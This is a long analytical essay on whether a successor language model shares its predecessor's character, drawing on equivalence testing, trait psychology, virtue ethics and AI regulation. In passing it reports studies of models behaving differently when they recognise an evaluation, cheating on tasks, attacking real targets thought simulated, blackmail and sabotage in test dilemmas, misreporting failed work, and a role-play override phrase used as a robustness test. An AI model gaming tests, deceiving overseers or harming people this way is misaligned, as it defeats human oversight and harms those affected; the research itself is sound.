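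Suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0003, and the riskiest has 0.018. The values of −ln *p* are about 8 and 4, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves −ln *p*. If the pattern continues, the forecast is:

| Number of prompts | Expected probability for the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0003 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | Measured |
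| 10,000 | 0.14 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.37 | Forecast |

Even if a model refused nearly every time in the test, some prompts in actual use would then get it to comply more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on prompts that asked how to make dangerous substances. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also generated 100,000 sets of instructions that told a model to act as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases where a forecast is most useful, when no prompt in the small sample made the bad choice more likely than not.

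The method assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Attackers who adapt to the model and users who find new purposes for it both violate this assumption. Extrapolation from ten prompts is also sensitive to which prompts were sampled. The researchers tested the method over at most a thousandfold increase. They also warn that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match a model's behavior in open-ended tasks.

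Measuring the probabilities can also take a lot of sampling. For one model, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million replies in all. Such forecasts could show that a successor is far more dangerous than its predecessor, but their errors, which can reach a factor of ten, are too large to show that two small risks are equal.

### Finding contexts where a difference would matter

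More trials don't help if the important situations are missing from the sample. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 puts a model in a position to do serious harm, and two models always choose differently on those prompts but match on all the rest. Their average distance is 0.0001, which would pass almost any margin, and a random sample of 5,000 prompts would contain none of them about 61 percent of the time.

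A tester therefore has to write high-stakes scenarios. To find out whether a model would misuse access to a company's accounts, someone has to create the accounts, the employees' messages and software that responds plausibly to whatever the model does. A paraphrase test can use an existing list of questions, but each of these scenarios is a small engineering project. The tester ends up running a few scenarios many times, which gives little evidence about other situations.

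Inconsistencies in an invented company can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for this awareness. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's audits linked such awareness to some of the model's choices, but cheema notes that the company published almost nothing about how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behavior.

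A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, as Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In November 2026, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave it a task that tempted it to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same comparison for its predecessor gave a very different result:

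| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line announcing the test doubles the measured gap between the two models, from 23 points to 46. Such a line could also hide a difference, if both models behaved well when they recognized a test but only one behaved well when it didn't. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from one task. Even without the line, the model may not believe the task is real, so 34 percent may not be its rate in ordinary use.

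Bad behavior still counts as evidence when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 attacked real outsiders, and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Because a model that mistakes real people for part of a test can harm them, the paper recommends treating bad acts as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior is weaker evidence, because a model that suspects a test may be behaving well for that reason. A claim that two models make the same choices depends largely on this weaker evidence.

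### The four grades compared

Distributional equivalence is the strictest grade but not the hardest to test. A few hundred samples from ordinary prompts are often enough to refute it. Confirming it in full is out of reach for long texts, because of the worst-case bound that *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2020) proves for any error probability. Decision equivalence ignores most differences in wording, so testers have only a few choices to count, but it has to hold in the situations that are hardest to find, build and disguise.

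In the table below, a failure means the test detected a difference larger than chance would explain. For the paraphrase and decision grades, a pass means two one-sided tests placed the difference within a margin fixed in advance.

| Grade | Access needed | Trials per context, for each model | What one failure proves | What a pass proves | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Replies under greedy decoding | One with batch-invariant software, otherwise several | The top tokens differ at some point, perhaps only because of rounding | The models have the same top token at each step of the tested texts | Numerical noise where two tokens nearly tie |
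| Distributional | Sampled replies; a trusted copy of one model allows stronger tests | About 10 on each of 25 prompts for common alterations; impractically many in the worst case | The output distributions differ, perhaps only because of serving settings | There is no difference of a kind and size that the test could reliably detect | Undocumented serving settings |
| Paraphrase | Sampled replies and a judge of meaning | About 430 for an answer given half the time and a margin of 10 points | The models convey some meaning at different rates, if the judge is equally accurate on both | The rates of the listed meanings are within the margin in the tested contexts | The judge's mistakes |
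| Decision | A realistic setting in which each model can act | About 5,000 for rates near 3% and a margin of 1 point; 300,000 clean trials to limit a rate to 1 in 100,000 | The models choose differently in that scenario | The rates of each choice are within the margin in the tested scenarios, though perhaps not outside tests | Missing scenarios and models that recognize tests |

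## How much sameness a character trait requires

A developer who says that a successor model has the same character is claiming that the two models share traits, such as honesty or caution. A trait is a disposition, meaning something one tends to do over many occasions. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what kind of disposition it is, and their accounts imply different things about what two models with the same trait would share.

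### Averages, distributions and profiles

On the simplest account, a trait is an amount. A very conscientious person generally behaves more conscientiously than others, and any variation from one situation to the next is noise. On this account, two models are equally honest if they are honest equally often overall.

The account predicts that the people who are most conscientious in one situation will also be among the most conscientious in others. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, review decades of studies in which the correlations between people's behavior in different situations were above zero but low. Averaging over many situations gives a stable measurement but discards information about where and when people differ. Mischel and Shoda compare these averages to climate figures, which show that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles but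 not how the weather in either city will change.

In 2001, the psychologist William Fleeson proposed treating a trait as a distribution of momentary states. As *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* explains, the distribution includes both a person's average and how much the person varies around it. Someone might be talkative at lunch and silent an hour later, and their extraversion is the distribution of such states over weeks. According to *How Stable, Really?*, traits are moderately consistent over long periods, but people also vary a great deal in the short term.

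On Fleeson's account, two models would need the same average and spread of behavior to share a trait. A model that is slightly misleading in every conversation has a different trait from one that is honest in most conversations and lies outright in a few. But the distribution doesn't show which situations produce which behavior. Models E and G from the earlier invoice example have the same average approval rate and the same spread, but they usually approve different kinds of faulty invoice.

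Mischel and Shoda describe personality partly as a profile of "if this situation, then that response", which they call a behavioral signature. Their main evidence comes from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. They noted how the child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or threatened them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult warned, punished or praised them.

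For each situation, the researchers measured how far a child's rate of some behavior, such as verbal aggression, was above or below the average for all the children. This removed the effects that all the children shared, such as getting angrier when teased. A child's pattern of differences across situations on one set of occasions partly predicted the pattern on another, which wouldn't happen if the differences were noise. The average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. One child was far more aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child approached. A second child's aggression was highest relative to the others' when another child approached.

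On this account, two models share a trait if their profiles are similar. The profiles need not match perfectly, because the children's profiles matched their own earlier ones only moderately. Limited observation explains part of the mismatch, but nobody would conclude that most of the children had changed character over one summer.

The tester also has to describe situations by the features that affect behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) gives the example of a person who becomes defensive about criticism at both the bowling alley and the office. An observer who sorted situations by place would miss the similarity. For testing a language model's honesty, "the truth would disappoint the user" is therefore a more useful description of a situation than "the user asks about a poem".

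### Choosing well for the right reasons

Virtue ethics, an approach to moral philosophy that gives character a central place, sets a higher standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) defines a virtue as a deep-rooted disposition to notice, value, feel, choose and act in certain ways. Someone who tells the truth only because they fear the consequences of lying isn't honest in this sense. An honest person treats the fact that a statement would be a lie as a strong reason not to make it. This outlook also leads them to prefer honest colleagues and dislike stories about clever swindles.

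The entry calls it reckless to attribute a virtue to somebody after a single act, or even a series of similar acts, because a virtue affects so many kinds of behavior. Similarly, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* says that a person who is reliably truthful with friends but lies to parents and teachers isn't someone we would call honest.

On this account, two models with the same virtue would have to respond to the same considerations. Their choices can partly show whether they do. A tester could present the same temptation to lie twice, once where the user can check the answer and once where nobody can. If only one model lies more often when nobody can check, the two are responding to different considerations, even if they are equally truthful when users can check. Whether two models must also have the same reasons when their choices don't differ is a separate question.

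Honesty also leaves room for judgment, so two honest people can answer the same question differently. According to the entry, an honest person need not be tactless, because the truth of a remark is a reason for making it but not always a decisive one. Virtue comes in degrees, and most fairly virtuous people have blind spots, such as being less than candid about their family background.

### Are there any broad traits?

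The philosopher John Doris argued in *Lack of Character* (2002) that most people don't have broad traits such as honesty or compassion. A broad trait would have to appear both repeatedly in the same kind of situation (stability) and across very different situations (consistency). Doris accepts that people's behavior is stable but argues that experiments count against consistency.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three of the experiments. In one, 88 percent of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 4 percent of those who hadn't. In another, 70 percent of participants who were alone tried to help when they heard a crash and a woman's scream in the next room, but only 7 percent did when a stranger beside them didn't react. In the third, 65 percent obeyed an order to give a screaming victim what they believed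 were shocks of up to 450 volts.

Most people did help in some of these conditions. Doris objects that a compassionate person's willingness to help shouldn't depend on finding a coin or on a stranger's silence. Instead of broad traits, Doris accepts "local" ones that each cover a narrow type of situation. Webber (2006), in *Virtue, Character and Situation*, gives the example of a trait that covers only sailing in rough weather.

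Some critics question the experiments. Other researchers had trouble replicating the dime study, although many later studies found that mood affects helping. In 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries, at least one bystander intervened 90.9 percent of the time. This doesn't show how likely any one person is to help, because on average there were about 16 bystanders per incident and fewer than four intervened.

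Other critics accept the results but attribute them to other dispositions. Participants who did nothing about the scream may have feared embarrassment, and those who gave the shocks may have put obedience ahead of compassion. The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar argues that behavior that looks inconsistent to an observer can make sense given the person's own values and goals. Defenders of Aristotle add that virtue has always been rare, so the finding that most people lack it doesn't refute virtue ethics. The philosopher Christian Miller suggests that most people have broad traits that are neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices.

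Some philosophers also cite Mischel and Shoda's profiles in reply to Doris. According to the Stanford entry, this reply is less conclusive than it may seem, because a person's stable profile could consist entirely of narrow traits.

A developer can claim continuity between two models even if virtue is rare, because the models can share a mixed trait or a vice. But if Doris is right, a match in some situations gives little reason to expect a match in others, so the claim covers only the kinds of situation that someone has tested. The replies make broad traits in people more plausible, but they don't establish that a language model has any. A tester therefore has to try widely different situations and word each one in several ways, as in the diabetes study.

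### The four grades and a proposed criterion

Greedy equivalence is too strict because it requires identical wording, and people rarely tell a story twice in the same words. It is also too lax, because models that meet it, such as A and B in the invoice example, can make very different choices when users sample from them.

Distributional equivalence is too strict because it requires models to match even in habits, such as a favorite color, that none of these accounts treats as part of a trait like honesty. Paraphrase equivalence ignores wording but is still too strict when a trait allows several good answers. For example, two models can be equally honest about a weak poem even if one tends to criticize the rhythm and the other the imagery, which are criticisms with different meanings.

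Decision equivalence comes closest to the sameness a character trait requires because it compares only choices. It needs a margin, since even the same person's choices don't match exactly from one occasion to the next. It also needs to be tested across a wide range of situations, since a match on only a few might reflect a local trait, one specific to those situations.

None of these accounts was written for comparing language models, but we can read them together as supporting the following criterion. Two models share a trait if they have similar probabilities of making the choices that the trait concerns, in each of a wide range of situations that didn't appear in either model's training. For every such situation *s* and every relevant choice *c*:

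|*P*(*c* | *s*) − *Q*(*c* | *s*)| ≤ *m*ₛ

Here *P* and *Q* are the two models, each probability is an average over several harmless wordings of the situation, and *m*ₛ is the margin for that situation.

The criterion compares models situation by situation because averaging would lose information in Mischel and Shoda's profiles. It compares probabilities because a model's most likely choice leaves out the variation that Fleeson counts as part of a trait. It excludes situations used in training because a match there may show only that the training worked on those examples, though a mismatch there would still be a reason to doubt that the models share the trait.

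The criterion applies to one trait at a time, so a claim about a whole character has to specify which traits it covers. The criterion does not assess whether a trait is good.

### Honesty in three situations

Suppose a developer claims that a successor is as honest as the old model, and in the same way. A tester writes three new situations and measures how often each model misleads the person it is talking to. The numbers in this example are invented, and the margin is 0.05.

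| Situation | Old model misleads | Successor misleads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks whether a dull manuscript is ready to send out | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| A manager asks whether the model has fixed a program, and it has failed to | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| A customer asks about a defect that the seller using the model would rather hide | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0 |

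The two models are equally honest on average, and their rates vary by a similar amount, but they meet the criterion only in the novelist's case. The old model is most likely to mislead someone when the seller would gain from it, and the successor when being honest would mean admitting its own failure. In 1,000 conversations with managers, the old model would give a misleading report about 40 times and the successor about 200 times.

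Even the match in the first row would fail paraphrase equivalence if the models prefer different criticisms. Suppose the old model criticizes the plot 60 percent of the time and the prose 30 percent, while the successor criticizes the plot 25 percent of the time and the prose 63 percent. The distance between the models is then 0.35 if we compare how often they express each meaning, but 0.02 if we count only whether they mislead the novelist.

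A correlation between profiles, the measure used for the children at the camp, would be too lenient on its own. A different successor with rates of 0.20, 0.14 and 0.30 would correlate perfectly with the old model, because every rate is exactly 0.10 higher, but it would mislead people much more often. Mischel and Shoda's theory covers a person's average level as well as the shape of the profile, and the criterion checks both.

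A successor with rates of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.17 would meet the criterion in all three situations. It would also hide the defect from about one customer in six, much as the old model did. If the defect could injure someone, a margin of 0.05 would be too wide for that situation. Most people would prefer the successor in the table, which hides the defect only 2 percent of the time, but a developer who chose it couldn't say that this part of the model's character was unchanged.

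Three situations are far too few to support a claim about honesty in general.

### How researchers measure a trained character

Developers train models to have particular characters but publish few details of their methods. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released a method that anyone can use. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, such as loving, sarcastic or malicious. They then trained three small models from different developers, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to prefer replies that another model had written in character over their own ordinary replies. Finally, they trained each model on 12,000 texts it had generated by describing its own character and holding conversations with itself.

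Because models' descriptions of themselves are unreliable, the researchers measured which traits a model preferred to express:

1. They drew two traits at random from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive".
2. They told the model to adopt one of the two without saying which, and gave it a request taken from a collection of real conversations.
3. A second model read the reply and judged which trait the first model had chosen.
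4. After 25,000 such judgments, they gave each trait an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players receive from their wins and losses.

Under the Elo formula used in chess, a trait rated 200 points above another would win about 76 percent of their contests. The three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona. Separately developed models can therefore acquire similar preferences among traits, so a successor doesn't have to start from its predecessor's weights to resemble it on this test.

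The test would not establish that two models share a trait under the proposed criterion. Each Elo score combines results from many different requests, so two models could rank the traits identically but express them in different situations. Being told to choose between two adjectives is also unlike facing a situation in which honesty has disadvantages. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity, and the judge in this test was the same model that wrote the in-character training replies.

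They also tested whether the personas would persist under pressure. In one test, they added instructions such as "ignore any role-play and answer naturally." On average, a classifier still recognized the intended persona more reliably in the trained models than in models that had only been given a description of it. In another test, the original model answered a question and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more." For Llama, the classifier's F1 score on these follow-up replies was 0.95 after the full training and 0.79 after training without the self-written texts.

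These tests come closer to Doris's question because they check whether a persona persists when the circumstances change. But the classifier may be recognizing tone instead of a pattern of choices. When a user asked where to buy steroids, both the loving and sarcastic versions of Llama refused to help. The loving one gently suggested healthier approaches, and the sarcastic one joked that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger.

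Capability scores are even less informative about character. Llama scored 67.4 percent on MMLU, a broad exam, before training on the loving persona and 65.3 percent after, a difference within the margin of error.

Training meant to shape a model's character in general may change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this often happens with efforts to shape Claude's character. This resembles Doris's view of people and gives testers a practical reason to use new situations. If the developer in the honesty example had trained the successor on requests for feedback about writing, the match in the novelist's case would be unsurprising and would be little evidence of how the model treats managers or customers.

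### Sameness for a particular purpose

Regulators and buyers often care more about whether a system still does its job properly than about its character. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, develops such a standard for when two AI systems are the same system. They must have the same technical function, such as detecting fractures in X-rays, and the same trustworthiness profile, which lists the commitments a system must meet to work properly, such as accuracy or fairness. They must also have the same trustworthiness level, a number that summarizes how well they meet those commitments.

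In Ferrario's simplest example, the only commitment is accuracy of at least 90 percent. A system has level 1 if it meets this commitment, level 0.5 if its accuracy is below 90 percent but at least 70, and level 0 otherwise. Systems with accuracies of 91 and 99 percent therefore count as the same, even if they make different mistakes. Two parcel-sorting machines with different neural networks can be the same sorting system. But if two hospitals buy identical copies of a fracture detector and only one retrains it carefully, the copies can become different systems.

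Ferrario requires equal levels because a rule that accepted close ones would not be transitive, so small changes across successive versions of a model could add up to a large one. Broad bands like those in the example make equality achievable, but they create abrupt boundaries. Systems with accuracies of 89.9 and 90.1 percent would count as different, even though they are much closer than systems with 91 and 99 percent, which would count as the same.

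In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) applies the standard to the European Union's AI Act. Providers must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. If a provider later makes a "substantial modification", the Act treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

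Ferrario gives the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it every night for about a month, adds rules to reduce unfairness between age groups, and changes how it explains its decisions. The provider says it is still the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment. On Ferrario's account, the original system no longer exists unless its commitments allowed for these changes and its trustworthiness level held up.

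The Act has no explicit test for whether two systems on the market at once are the same. In another of Ferrario's examples, a vendor offers airports two face-recognition systems and charges much more for the faster one. The authorities consider them equivalent because passengers have to queue anyway. Ferrario's answer depends on whether speed is one of the commitments and, if so, whether the two systems have equal levels. *Operational Identity* (2026) credits this approach with making one standard of identity explicit, but leaves open whether trustworthiness is the right basis.

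The standard and the criterion for shared traits can give different answers. Suppose a company's only commitment about honesty is that its assistant misleads people less than 15 percent of the time on average. Both models in the honesty example mislead people 11.3 percent of the time, so they meet the commitment equally well, although they mislead different people for different reasons. Separate limits for managers and customers could distinguish the two models. Conversely, a company could move an unchanged model from customer service to medical triage, which would give it a new purpose without changing its character.

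A general-purpose assistant is harder to judge by its purpose. Ferrario notes that equating a system's function with its intended purpose works for most high-risk systems but needs care with large language models. The same model may review novels, report on software and answer customers' questions, and a claim about its honesty is meant to cover all these uses.

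## Whether manner, reasons and inner workings must match as well

The proposed criterion for a shared trait compares only choices. Two models could meet it and still talk differently, choose for different reasons or compute their answers differently. Someone who finds the criterion too lenient could also require manner, reasons and inner workings to match.

### Recognizing a manner

People who use a chat assistant every day often feel that they can recognize it from the way it conducts a conversation. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, asks what someone recognizes when they call a piece of text "so Claude". It can't simply be that Claude wrote the text, because a person can write a convincing parody and Claude can follow an instruction to sound like something else. Loi separates the possible objects of recognition:

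- Verbal tics are recurring phrases and rhythms, such as calling part of an argument "load-bearing".
- A public stereotype is the set of tics that people associate with Claude and expect from an imitation.
- A projectible character is a pattern of tendencies that carries over to new tasks, so that observers can predict replies they have never seen. For example, a model might look for the step on which an argument depends and point it out, whatever words it uses.

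Loi compares this with the guitarist David Gilmour's style. Experienced listeners can recognize an unfamiliar solo as Gilmour-like. A shallow copyist repeats well-known phrases but can't maintain the style in a new piece.

To test whether people recognize more than Claude's tics, Loi proposes having raters score how Claude-like a reply is without knowing its source. The tester would remove branding and familiar phrases, vary the task, prompt and length, and check the results with new replies and new raters. If agreement among the raters still exceeded a suitable baseline and their judgments supported predictions, Loi thinks a real character would be the best explanation. Loi hasn't run the test and accepts that it might reveal only a stereotype.

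The classifiers identified a reply's source even after paraphrasing, but this doesn't settle the question, because they could have relied on length or layout, cues that Loi's test would have to rule out. Testing a successor this way would also require replies from competitors' models, because raters might otherwise respond to features that all chat assistants share.

### What GPT-4o's users missed

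In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company restored the model within days, but removed it again in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that some users had preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". Only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimates could be about 100,000 people.

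Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from 381 accounts during nine days of the first protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user dismissed the claim that GPT-5 was smarter, writing, "A lot of smart people are assholes." Another compared using GPT-5 to "meeting a new person".

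Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used a language model to sort a larger collection of 61,846 posts, which runs to March 2026. Of the 22,879 classifiable posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 30.6 percent cited its interaction style or the quality of its responses, and 36.7 percent cited trust or the continuity of a relationship.

These posts show that some users care a great deal about manner, although people who join a protest may not represent users in general. The posts don't show how much of the change was in manner. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran GPT-4o and two later models through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each, and had an automated tool score every reply from 1 to 10. The average empathy score was 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. If we treat the 70 conversations with each model as independent,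 a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to +0.3 points, so the two models were close on this scale.

The models differed more in some of their choices. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-5-mini was also somewhat more likely to give advice that, under the scoring rules, only professionals should give.

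This doesn't prove the users wrong about GPT-4o's warmth. The first author's company makes the scoring tool, and no people rated the replies. The instructions also told every model to "be warm", which could have hidden a difference in their usual manner. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model. But some of what users experienced as coldness may have come from different choices. Fortune reports that users partly blamed newer safeguards, which discourage the kinds of relationships they had formed with GPT-4o.

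### Whether manner is part of character

The best argument for requiring manner to match is that some traits consist partly of manner. A doctor who delivers a diagnosis brusquely can be as honest as one who delivers it gently, but is less kind. If GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, users who said the model's character had changed were right about its warmth, even if the two models were equally honest.

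However, a developer can change much of a model's manner without retraining it. In January 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing the model's hidden instructions. Users can also adjust the model's warmth and use of emoji, and few people would say that turning off emoji gives a model a new character.

Other changes in manner affect the content of a model's answers. Wu recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering and agreeable. Such a change in tone can mislead users, for example when the model praises a bad business plan.

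Much of what Loi includes in a Claude-like character also consists of choices, such as which point to treat as important and how to handle disagreement. A tester can check these like any other choice, for example by seeing whether a model mentions a serious flaw that the user didn't ask about. Favorite phrases and rhythms help people recognize a character, but a successor could lose them and keep the character. Manner therefore has to match only where it is part of the claimed trait, as it is with warmth.

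### The same choice for different reasons

Models A and D in the invoice example approve the same share of unsigned invoices. When they refuse, A usually objects to the missing signature and D to the supplier. Suppose the next unsigned invoice comes from a supplier that the company has trusted for years. If the models' stated reasons guide their choices, the objection to the supplier disappears. Suppose all of its probability moves to approval:

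| Sender of the unsigned invoice | A approves | D approves |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar supplier | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Trusted supplier | 0.40 | 0.85 |

The models matched perfectly on the original invoice, but they are now 0.45 apart. This gap is the argument for requiring the same reasons, because reasons determine what a model does in cases nobody has tested.

Training experiments at Anthropic show that a match on familiar cases can carry over poorly to new ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22 percent of them on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI always resisted the temptation lowered the rate only to 15 percent.

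They next changed how they generated the answers, so that the AI was more likely to discuss its values as well as resist. This reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger dataset to about 1 percent. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

A much smaller dataset contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Although the AI in these conversations never had to resist a temptation itself, training on them improved the test result as much as the largest set of near-copies did, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better in the audits. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude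 should behave and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories didn't focus on blackmail.

Two finished products showed a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies of the dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. Claude Opus 4.5 had no such training and almost never did either. A tester who looked only at the blackmail test would have found the two models almost equivalent, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the near-copies.

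Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than showing good behavior alone, and that doing both seems to work best. The quality of the answers also mattered. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, the misbehavior rate on the test was 19 percent. Their results don't establish that the trained models act for the reasons they give, because "reasoning" in these datasets means the explanation in the visible reply, and models' statements about themselves are an unreliable guide to their choices.

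The reason behind an output can also change what a model learns from it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss models that were trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests and then, in unrelated conversations, expressed a desire to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues suggest that training makes a model more like the kind of character who would write the replies it is trained on. Someone who secretly adds a security flaw is probably malicious, while someone who adds one on request is only following instructions.

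In all these cases, the models eventually behave differently. The criterion can therefore detect the difference without a separate requirement about reasons, as long as the test situations vary the considerations that might matter, such as the supplier's reputation. Reasons are most useful for deciding which situations to test.

Virtue ethics seems to require more than matching behavior, because it counts having the right reasons as part of honesty. But those reasons also affect other choices, such as which colleagues an honest person prefers, and a tester can check for such effects by letting a language model choose whom to work with. If two models had different reasons but made the same choices and gave the same advice and explanations in every possible situation, they would differ only in their inner workings.

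### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that even a perfect match in behavior can leave out something important. He imagines an enormous but finite list of every conversation that people could type in an hour. Programmers keep only the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would.

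When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the person's reply, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth line. It can respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

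Nobody could build this machine, but Block only needs it to be conceivable, because his argument is about what we mean by intelligence. A more practical example is a person who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that the person is good at chess.

We can extend the argument to character. If Aunt Bertha is honest, the machine gives honest answers to every question, but it seems wrong to say that the machine values the truth. If so, two systems could make the same choices in every possible situation without sharing a character.

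*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes this conclusion and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behavior instead of its inner processes. But even if Block is right, Block's argument rules out only certain ways of producing behavior and doesn't require all intelligent systems to work alike. Block also imagines Martians who write for our journals and trade with us but have very different psychological mechanisms, and says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". By the same reasoning, two language models could share a character even if they work differently inside, as long as neither merely looks up its answers.

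A successor that had memorized good responses to a published list of scenarios would be a limited version of Block's machine. The criterion guards against this by keeping some situations out of training.

### Persona vectors

Researchers can now find parts of a model's inner workings that affect its character. While a model processes text, its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe how researchers use them to find a persona vector, a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. The researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and subtract one average from the other:

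persona vector = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

A model is more likely to show the trait when its activations move in the vector's direction. Researchers can strengthen the trait by adding a multiple of the vector to the activations, or weaken it by subtracting one, so the vector is part of what causes the behavior.

Researchers had three models play 275 roles and recorded the average activations for each role. Four directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation among the roles in Google's Gemma 2. Roles such as teacher and librarian were at one end of the most important direction, close to the model's usual helpful persona, and roles such as ghost and demon were at the other.

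In a long conversation about its own experience, a model gradually moved away from the helpful end and began to claim it was conscious. When the researchers limited how far its activations could move, these claims disappeared. Beckmann and Butlin then ran a small experiment on a similar conversation, leaving the text unchanged but altering the activations the model had stored for its own earlier replies. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original activations and a "language model" with the altered ones.

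Beckmann and Butlin use this research to ask whether a model's character resides only in the conversation where it appears or also in the model itself. They take the second possibility seriously because the model contains the mechanisms for the character even when they are inactive, and a new conversation can activate them again. They note that the evidence for stable, separate characters inside a model is still partial.

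Requiring a successor to have the same persona vectors as its predecessor would mean little if the two models were trained separately, because each has its own space of activations, and the same list of numbers can represent different things. A tester could instead compare how the directions organize behavior, but different models may match too easily. The most important direction ranked the 275 roles very similarly in Gemma, Qwen and Llama, with correlations above 0.92, though nobody presents these three as the same character. In the diabetes study, too, models contained similar information about patients' risk but made different choices.

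The more basic reply is that character is a disposition, and different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. One thermostat may use a metal strip that bends as it cools and another an electronic sensor, but both turn on the heating at 18 degrees. Loi takes this view of Claude's character. It might come from a single compact pattern of activations or from many scattered causes, so failing to find a compact pattern wouldn't show that the character is unreal.

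Inner workings are still useful as evidence, especially when a model may be behaving well because it recognizes a test. If a vector that normally predicts deception is strongly active while a model gives honest answers, the tester has reason to try other situations. Outsiders can read a model's activations if its weights are published, but Loi knows of no public way to read Claude's.

### The character and its bearer

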